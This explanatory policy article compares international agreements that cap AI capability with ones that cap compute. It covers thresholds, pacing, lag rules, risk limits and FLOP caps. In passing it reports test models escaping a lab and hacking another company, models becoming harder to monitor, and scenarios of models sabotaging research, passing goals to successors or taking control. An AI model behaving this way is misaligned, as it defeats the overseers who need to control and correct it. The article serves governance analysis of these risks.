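# Limiting AI capabilities or limiting compute: how two kinds of international agreement affect the AI race

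## What do the two kinds of limit restrict, and what is an AI race?

An international agreement to slow AI is a promise among companies or states to hold back the most capable AI systems, on the understanding that the others will too. Proposed agreements are of two kinds. One limits capability, meaning what the systems may be able to do or how fast that may grow. The other limits inputs, the resources used to build the systems, and above all computing power. Either kind would mainly restrict frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples.

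### What goes into a frontier model, and what comes out

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well or completes the tasks its developer sets. Training needs data, algorithms (the methods the computer uses to adjust the numbers) and researchers to find better algorithms. It also needs an enormous amount of calculation, called compute.

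Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, separate two meanings of "compute". It can mean the hardware, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, or the amount of calculation that a job uses. That amount is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26, while a hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would need less than twelve days. A rule on total FLOP therefore differs from a rule on hardware, because a developer with few chips can always run them for longer.

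Training competes with other uses for those chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of rival developers, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The baseline assumes that half the compute goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research, and the rest to customers. The trade-off itself is real, because a chip used for one purpose is not available for the others. Several proposals to slow AI would change how developers divide their compute among these uses.

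Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. If methods become four times as efficient, 10^25 FLOP yields as much capability as 4 × 10^25 FLOP did with the old methods. Effective compute, which is 4 × 10^25 FLOP in this example, can grow even if the number of chips stays the same.

The newest input is AI labour. Models now write much of the code and run some of the experiments used to develop their successors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how research on the next model speeds up as models improve. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It is unclear how strong the effect has been so far. IFP, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence after the summer of 2026 and found good evidence that companies are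 automating their research, but much less that this has already sped up AI progress. Anthropic's own measurements showed its recent Mythos models above the earlier trend, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August.

All of this produces capability, which in practice means performance on tests such as programming jobs, mathematics problems, simulated cyberattacks, or tasks ranked by how long a skilled person would need for them. No single test measures every capability, but a negotiator who wanted one number could use a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places results from many tests on a common scale. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a composite of this kind, with some of the tests kept private so that companies find it harder to train for them.

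### Engine size and road speed

Suppose a government wants fewer deaths on its roads. It could limit the size of car engines, or it could limit speed.

An inspector can check an engine at the factory, before anyone drives the car. But an engine limit covers only one cause of speed, and a manufacturer who learns to build lighter cars will get more speed from the same engine. A speed limit addresses the danger more directly, however the car is built. However, somebody has to measure speed on the road, and drivers slow down when they see a camera.

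Compute corresponds to the engine, algorithmic efficiency to the lighter car, and capability to the speed. But a driver can check the speedometer at any moment and slow down, whereas a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, or at best partway through. For this reason, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its limits in FLOP, using compute as a proxy for capability that developers can estimate in advance. According to its notes, limits on capability itself would be preferable.

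A policy can therefore aim to limit one thing by restricting another. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats restraint on capability as the goal and identifies the narrow supply chain for chips as the best source of leverage. People who argue for compute limits usually want to limit capability too. Supporters of the two kinds of agreement mostly disagree about whether a treaty can more usefully set limits on capability or on compute.

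### A ceiling, a trigger, a rate limit and a cap

Public debate often confuses four different rules that are all called "limits". Suppose the best model today scores 100 on a test that all parties accept.

A capability ceiling would bar anyone from building a model that scores above 120 while the agreement holds. The clearest real example is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) until certain conditions are met. The letter has more than 50,000 signatories, according to the newsletter *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*.

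If the same 120 is a trigger, a developer whose model exceeds it must take a further step, such as reporting to a regulator, admitting outside testers or adding safeguards, and may then carry on. The required step can be severe. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities halt some of its research, and that the other developers halt too once they hear of it. This is close to a ceiling, but the halt begins with a test result and covers only certain activities. Ceilings and triggers are both capability thresholds, which are stated levels of measured ability at which an agreement requires something.

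A trigger can also be set in terms of compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations that developers could exceed as long as they reported it. Pistillo and colleagues defend using compute thresholds this way, to pick out models that merit a closer look, but warn against treating the number as a measure of danger in itself. Readers therefore can't judge how severe a law is from its FLOP figure unless they also know what happens above it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international agreements, distinguishes strict thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals give figures, and three of those include both kinds, with the licensing requirement starting well below the ban.

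A rate limit restricts how fast capability rises but sets no final cap. For example, the best score might be allowed to rise by no more than ten points a year. Rate limits include "pacing", a term that came into general use in 2026 for deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. AI Futures Project defines pacing more exactly, as controlling the date at which models above a given capability appear in a given jurisdiction. The rationale for a rate limit is that safety research and public institutions also make progress, but more slowly, and capability should not get too far ahead of them.

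An input limit restricts the resources that go into AI development, regardless of how the models score on tests. The most common is a compute cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on the operations a developer may use in a given period from caps on the hardware it may own. Other input limits restrict the number of researchers or the use of AI models in AI research. A rule that companies must use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers is also an input limit, because it leaves at most 30 per cent for research.

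Real proposals combine the two kinds of limit. For example, AI Futures Project suggests that the United States government cap the share of compute that companies may use for research, then tighten or loosen the cap according to measured AI capability. Auditors would check companies' compute use against the cap.

### How fast, how careless, how close

For judging an agreement, it is useful to say that AI developers are racing when they move faster, or take less care, than they would if they did not fear being overtaken. Any contest to build the best model could also count as a race, but the narrower definition separates racing from ordinary hard work. Its drawback is that nobody can observe what the same developers would do without that fear.

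The first is speed, which theorists often reduce to a single choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each pick a number at every date, from zero for a pause to one for full speed. Gan instead uses the share of compute that goes to capability research. To put a number on "faster than they otherwise would", Gan compares three developers racing with the same three bound by one rule that serves their joint interest. Going from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months when they race and 69 months under the common rule. Gan takes the 18 months as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the size of the gap is an illustration, not a forecast.

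A developer can also take less care, by moving chips or staff from safety work to capability work, shortening the tests before a release, or letting a model run with less supervision. Gan holds the safety share fixed, so the gap between 18 and 69 months comes from speed alone. In practice, speed and care can change independently. Developers might slow down and still skimp on testing. They might also accept audits and keep their pace, as six companies did in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which by Gan's account covers safety controls but not speed.

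The third quantity, closeness, can be measured in three ways, which Gan (2026) separates in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper about rival states. The capability gap is the difference between the two sides' scores. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. Rivals with the same calendar lag can have very different catch-up times. In the paper's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from what it learns from the leader, and it learns less as the gap closes. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

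Published figures for the American lead over China differ partly because they measure different things. AI Futures Project put the lead at about four to eight months, and think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported in Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), had the best American model just 2.7 per cent ahead in March in the Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes between rival answers. American companies could be only slightly ahead in users' preferences and still be some months ahead in research, but neither lead is comfortable.

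Either kind of limit could slow AI progress without making developers more careful or less afraid of being overtaken, and it could make them less careful or more afraid. Under a compute cap that applies equally to everyone, all developers slow down, but a laggard that started well below the cap may keep growing until it reaches it, and so draw closer to the leader. A developer that can no longer buy more chips also has a new reason to take some away from safety research. A capability ceiling could have a similar effect, since the leader would have to stop there while the others caught up. But rivals who trust that nobody can pull ahead may relax and take more care.

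### Who would have to agree

The smallest agreement is among companies in one country, where the government can impose terms if the companies fail to settle them. A wider one would join companies from different countries, such as American and Chinese developers, which answer to no common authority. The widest is among states, each responsible for the developers in its territory. As *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes it, each company can slow itself but not the others, and the same is true of countries. AI Futures Project estimates that restraint by the United States alone would gain at most a year or so before China catches up, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

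This was mostly a subject for researchers until the summer of 2026, when it became practical. The US government had already shown that it could hold models back. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another (Fortune, 2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company's systems (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter asking for a way to slow AI. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later 1,386, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

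In the letter Pacing the Frontier (2026), the signatories write that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter asks for the means to slow down but does not yet call for a slowdown. It also found that the signatories agree less than their shared signatures suggest. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing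 would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panic. Washington and Beijing have since agreed on a channel for AI incident alerts, but in November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

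The signatories did not choose between the two kinds of limit either. IFP call "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and under their own version AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wrote about pacing "the riskiest capabilities" beside his signature. His wording suggests a limit on what models can do, but the request itself would fit a cap on chips just as well.

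## What would a capability-threshold agreement require?

A promise to hold back "the riskiest capabilities" commits nobody to anything until the parties agree on what to measure, who measures it, what level is too high, what a developer must do on reaching that level, and what evidence would let it continue. Two proposals published within hours of each other on 30 November 2026 show how much remains undecided. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would hold back models whose capabilities had outpaced their safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argued for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

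### What the text has to settle

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. (Formally, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next word.) OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable by teaching it to reason for longer, without changing its perplexity. If the agreement named no measure, each developer could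 pick a test on which its own model looked less capable.

The agreement would also need someone other than the developer to measure capabilities. OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei would have government agencies or licensed third parties do the testing. Someone must still decide what counts as a satisfactory result. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's AI law and another for its own use.

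Neither proposal specifies how high the threshold should be. Amodei would leave the number to a qualified agency, which makes practical sense because a score written into a statute could be obsolete before it took effect. AI Futures Project estimates that an enforceable American rule would take four to six years from the start of the process, even with steady political support. Rival states have no common agency, however, so a treaty would have to create one or supply a formula, and specify who decides when the parties disagree. Otherwise, every state could sign believing that the limit was above its own best model.

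An agreement must specify what happens at the threshold and at which stages of a model's life the rules apply. OpenAI's proposal names no penalty. Amodei would let regulators block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model. The last two matter because the OpenAI models that attacked another company's systems in July did so during a test, so a rule that applied only to released products would have missed them. The agreement must also specify what a developer at the threshold may still do, such as serving customers or studying the model it has.

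Finally, the parties need to know what would end a halt. OpenAI suggests that before passing the first threshold, developers should have to show that their models are monitorable, meaning that people can still oversee what the models do. It chose this criterion because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Without such a condition, a halt would either last forever, which few governments would agree to, or end when the most impatient party decided to end it. Anthropic's position is incomplete on this point, because Amodei promises to stop if he ever comes to believe that AI can't be built safely but, as thezvi complains, does not explain how he would find out.

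### Banning particular capabilities

The narrowest design tests only for specific, listed dangers. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The November version adds national security to the list and would still let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

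A capability-threshold agreement could forbid either a capability or a use. A ban on the capability would require that a model be unable to help design a pathogen, even when experts try to draw the knowledge out of it. The model could have that knowledge under a ban on the use, as long as safeguards stop people from getting at it. Amodei's general view is closer to a ban on uses, since he argues that the danger of misuse depends on what safeguards developers install and how they test them. Banning uses keeps more of the benefits for medicine, but it relies on safeguards that a thief who copies the model can remove.

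Some capabilities cannot be banned without also blocking legitimate uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break in or help the owner repair the flaw, and OpenAI lists defence against cyberattacks among its reasons for building smarter AI. The usual solution is to give the full capability only to vetted users, so the agreement would restrict access to the capability instead of banning it. Biological weapons are an easier case because far fewer people have a legitimate need for the dangerous capabilities.

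thezvi has a different worry, which is that the large developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test would change little by itself. Amodei's blocking power answers this on paper, though its force depends on what counts as "unacceptable". And a list can only include dangers that somebody has thought of.

### A ceiling on a general score

A ceiling on a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index does not need a list. Suppose the ceiling is 170 and two developers, Alder and Birch, have best models that score 170 and 167 respectively. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year.

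Alder must stop at once and cancel any training run it expects to end above 170, including further training of its current model. It may still sell that model, make it cheaper to run, and do safety research on it. Birch may gain three more points, which takes about eleven weeks at 14 points a year, and then it must stop too. In practice Birch may need longer, because followers learn partly from the leader and, as in Gan's model of rival states, learn less as the gap closes.

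The calculation treats progress as smooth, but scores jump with each new model. If Birch trains a new model every four months, each one gains between four and five points, and the next will score nearly 172. Birch would have to either train a smaller model, or test the new one repeatedly during training and stop at 170. Measurement error makes this harder. If the index is uncertain by two points either way, Alder's true score could be anywhere from 168 to 172, and the parties must decide in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt.

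Alder can also spend the halt looking for better training methods, which a plain ceiling on models doesn't forbid. If the parties later raise the limit to 175, Alder may reach it almost immediately. This matters especially for OpenAI's version, because OpenAI expects the limits to rise. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says they can increase as confidence in safety grows and "as human capabilities grow". He calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

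Others want a permanent ceiling. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and developers can build AI safely. The argument about authoritarian states works against a halt by one side but is much weaker against a halt that includes everyone, and thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support the latter. If he would not, his case against a ceiling must rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be made safe.

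Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, raises a more basic objection to any single score, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring's admission in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is "what the tests test". Brock may well be right, but a treaty only needs a number that tends to rise with the danger. A general index could still miss a dangerous model, for instance one that is mediocre at most things but excellent at designing its successor. AI Futures Project would therefore weight the index towards risky capabilities, especially automating AI research. Heavier weighting would make the general ceiling more like a list of particular dangers.

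### Keeping new models out of AI research

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement leaves the model legal and restricts one use of it. Amodei distinguishes AI that assists human researchers from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. To prevent the full version, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a much more capable model. During the wait, the developer could not use that model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model before it influences its successors.

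Amodei lists "pacing the frontier" as a separate principle, under which regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. He prefers this to caps on computing power. This principle could allow a very capable, well-secured model past the threshold, but the other principle would still require its developer to wait before using it for research on the next model.

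The lag rule from AI Futures Project is similar to Amodei's wait but far stricter. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's engineers report that the length of task its models can reliably complete alone doubles about every four months, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. At that pace, the newest model under a nine-month lag could handle tasks nearly five times as long as those the best model allowed to do research could handle. Under a 90-day wait, the tasks would be about 1.7 times as long.

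If the doubling time fell to two months, the ratio under the nine-month lag would be more than twenty. A lag of the same length therefore slows development more as AI progress speeds up. AI Futures Project thinks this could make people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself more willing to accept the rule, because if they are right, it will slow development very little. The rule also delays the point at which a model can sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get to use each model before it worked on the next one, which would give society more time to react.

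Anthropic is trying a much weaker version on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic's models would reach the level that worries him after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and six 90-day waits to about a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep using older models during each wait. Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, so Häggström's criticism applies more to the trial than to the proposed law.

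It is also unclear how anyone would enforce a speed limit. One commentator quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* had no idea how to measure it. A waiting period partly avoids this problem because days are easy to count. But Amodei's version applies only to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, so a developer could avoid it by releasing a series of small updates, each only slightly more capable than the last. The lag rule covers every model, so it doesn't require a test of capability, but it does need a definition of when training has finished.

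Both rules require auditors to decide what counts as AI research. For example, they would have to decide whether a model that fixes a fault in data-centre software has helped to build the next model. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could work this out with practice. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies learned to exploit them. Another variant would replace the model's age with a fixed capability level, above which no model would be allowed to do AI research. The group thinks this would be practical for a single country only if the level were fairly high.

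Amodei (2026) argued in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies need not lose their commercial position, or the United States its lead, through coordinated pacing. A wait fits that argument better than a general halt does, because the developer can keep selling the new model and using it for security work while its American rivals wait too. Competition with China is a harder problem. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, and 90 days is a quarter to a half of that. The lead would shrink by less than 90 days, since American research would continue with older models and Chinese developers would have less new work to copy. But several waits in a row could shrink the lead considerably if China did not adopt the same rule.

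### Limiting the risk itself

Every design so far uses capability as a proxy for danger. AI Futures Project's most ambitious option is to limit the danger directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as an employee. Each would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, such as AI systems irreversibly taking control from people. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a limit.

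The group's example starts with AI that can fully automate programming and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. Getting from one to the other at full speed takes a year and a half and carries a 75 per cent chance of takeover. The assessors judge that regulation could reduce the chance to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, that is roughly 1 per cent per company per month.

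Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 per cent. If the companies slowed down and took three years at the same monthly risk, the total would rise to about 66 per cent. A slowdown under this rule therefore helps only if it lowers the monthly risk, and a longer transition needs a lower monthly limit.

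These are very high risks to permit. The American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 per cent a month is about 14,000 times that per hour. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its figure is high, but thinks even this might be very hard to achieve when AI is changing so quickly. It would tighten the limit if China regulated too and relax it if China sped up.

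This approach is attractive because, unlike a fixed lag or ceiling, it would reward companies for whatever reduced the risk. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model, whereas a speed limit would only make the company continue more slowly. Companies could jointly adopt safer methods that were ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower all their scores. They could also move quickly when they had strong evidence of safety.

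This rule depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. Companies would lobby them, and a government could use them to punish a firm it disliked, with no way for the firm to prove bias. The assessors would also need a definition of takeover that identifies one early enough to act. "More than a billion people are dead" is clear but much too late, while "the chief executive can no longer switch off the data centre" is early enough but harder to define precisely. Existing outside reviews, such as the one by the evaluation group METR, give no numerical estimates of risk. AI Futures Project accepts most of these criticisms and proposes starting with simpler rules, then moving to this one as the assessors gain experience. That seems sensible, although a company under a simple rule that suits it may resist the change.

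### Spacing out releases

Governments could instead require a minimum interval between frontier releases, say six months. Anyone can see when a company puts a model on sale, so this rule is the easiest of the designs to police. The interval would give schools, employers and security teams time to adjust to each model. It would also slow rivals who train their own models on the outputs of the newest public models.

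Yet a release interval does not slow research. A developer that gains 14 points a year could release two models a year, each seven points better than the last, without slowing down. The company could use new models to write code for their successors long before releasing them. The lag rule tends to put public use before internal research, whereas a release interval on its own could widen the gap between the models a company has and those the public knows about. Defenders of a release interval could reply that misuse by customers is a serious danger in its own right. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which makes the release date depend on safeguards rather than a fixed schedule. To address recursive self-improvement, though, a release interval would have to be combined with a rule on internal use.

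### From one company to rival states

Amodei's September plan starts with a step a company can take without its rivals' consent, which is to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic has begun to do this. Companies in democratic countries could then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though they would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments.

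Within that last step, some kinds of agreement are much easier than others. An incident hotline doesn't require either side to give up any capability, and Amodei has welcomed the White House's steps to set one up with China. An agreement on the pace of development requires much more, and he considers it "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. In the meantime, he wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, partly through export controls on chips, so that they have room to slow down.

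In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". Such language may make a capability-threshold agreement, already the hardest kind to reach, even harder. Falcucci accepts that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but he would begin talks with what both sides stand to lose, as in the Cold War talks on limiting strategic arms.

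The choice of design also changes when the parties are states. AI Futures Project points out that an international agreement could give more time to develop something as demanding as a risk limit. But a risk limit would require the United States and China to accept the same assessors, and they would agree much more easily on a date or a test score than on whose judgement to trust.

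## What would a limit on compute or other inputs require?

States might agree on how many chips each of them has even if they can't agree on whose judgement to trust. A treaty could also limit data, researchers or the ideas they may pursue, but inspectors would find these much harder to count. Somebody has to build, sell and ship chips, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and can cross borders in seconds. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

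Very few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory the chips need. A government that wants to track new chips therefore has only a handful of factories to watch, although China is building its own supply chain. The price of the chips also makes them easier to track. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips (the usual unit of comparison) cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many.

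Compute is only a proxy for capability, and Aguirre, who favours caps on compute, calls them "a somewhat blunt tool". The effect of an agreement therefore depends heavily on which uses of chips it restricts.

### A cap on each training run

The most familiar design limits the FLOP used to train a single model. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed. At that rate, 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely) estimates that a run that size costs around a million dollars, which a great many companies could afford.

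If inspectors visited only the largest data centres, anyone with 1,000 chips in an ordinary warehouse could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP within a month, undetected. A cap on training runs therefore needs a second rule requiring owners to register even small clusters of chips. If registration began at 100 chips, an unregistered cluster just below that size could still reach the cap in under ten months. With 16 chips it would take about five years, which is too long to be practical.

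MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give governments 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent and bring it into a declared facility. Governments would then update their registers at least every 90 days. MIRI estimates that training on 16 H100s would take two years to reach the cap, assuming lower-precision arithmetic, which lets each chip do more operations per second. Even two years would be a very long time for a training run.

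A lower cap requires governments to find smaller clusters. A cluster of 1,000 chips that would take about 9.5 months to reach 10^25 FLOP would take 79 years to reach 10^27. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes banning training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) would set the limit at 10^27, as would Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence, monitoring or reporting above | Related limit on hardware or speed |
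|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | Registration and monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second; licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | For running a model: ban above 10^20 FLOP per second; reporting above 10^18 |

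The speed limits in *A Narrow Path* would serve much the same purpose as MIRI's 16-chip rule. A cluster running at full speed at 10^19 FLOP per second would take a little over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at 10^17 would take just as long to reach 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit instead restricts how fast a finished AI system may run, because he thinks a system could be dangerous by thinking too quickly as well as by being too capable. His limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is about the rated speed of 100,000 H100s running one system.

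### Why MIRI sets the cap so low and bans some research

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers use formulas called "scaling laws" to predict how a model's errors on text will shrink as its training compute grows. But MIRI points out that these formulas don't predict which abilities come with fewer errors, and that they assume methods and data stay the same. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard.

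It therefore chose a cap slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The gap leaves some room for better methods in the one or two years MIRI expected to pass before a treaty took effect. The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each. The treaty would let people keep using these models, since many are free to download and nobody could recall them. Its separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training would stop anyone from making them much more capable.

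The fog argument supports a low cap, but not 10^24 FLOP in particular, because the same reasoning could justify 10^23. MIRI calls its numbers best guesses and would let the treaty's technical body change them. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, but the United States and China would both have to agree for the change to last longer. The ability to change the threshold seems essential for any cap in FLOP, because the right number depends on training methods that nobody can foresee.

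One reader of MIRI's explanation argued that governments could not enforce the cap if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, because a single H100 could do that much computation in about three days.

MIRI would address this kind of problem by restricting research as well. If methods keep improving, ever smaller clusters can train equally capable models, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. In its draft, MIRI doubts that they could do this and considers it wrong in any case. A breakthrough, or a different approach to AI that needs far less compute, could have the same effect without warning.

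The draft would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and methods for training one model across many small sites. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run in writing.

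MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and the restrictions are by far the most intrusive part of its plan. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether a new algorithm for drug discovery also improves AI in general, which brings back some of the judgement that counting chips was supposed to avoid. They could also pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying capabilities, so even this treaty would partly depend on capability tests.

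### Capping or taxing a company's research

A cap on individual runs misses most of the compute that developers use to improve their models. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that final training runs take only about a tenth of a company's research and development compute, though the estimate is based mainly on one company in one year. Much of the rest goes into experiments, which produce most of the improvements in methods. felipecalerof would therefore cap each company's total research compute per year and put a progressive tax on use just below the cap. A separate cap on training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one very large model.

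For example, suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP a year, which is roughly what 80,000 H100s can do, and the tax starts at half of that. A start-up with 1,000 chips pays nothing. A company that uses 60,000 chips for research pays tax on the last 20,000, at a rate that rises as its use approaches the cap. A company with 200,000 chips has to use at least 120,000 of them for something other than research, such as serving customers.

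The argument for combining a cap and a tax comes from environmental economics. A cap is better when harm jumps suddenly at some level, because it keeps everyone below that level, while a tax is better when harm rises smoothly, because it discourages the least valuable uses first. felipecalerof would use the cap to address loss of control over AI and the tax to address slower social disruption. A tax is also more flexible, since companies can pay more as research becomes more valuable, but for the same reason it restrains them less over time.

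The government could raise a company's cap if the company made a convincing case that it could manage faster progress safely. This would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety. It would also make another compute rule depend on expert judgement.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as research. A company might label experiments as customer service, or split into several companies, each with its own allowance. An auditor could subtract the compute that served customers from the company's total, but a dishonest company could inflate the customer figure. Some cases are unclear even for an honest company, such as when a model writes text that will later train another model. felipecalerof would count any compute that the company controls and whose results help its research. That rule is sensible, but nearly everything an AI company does helps its research in some way.

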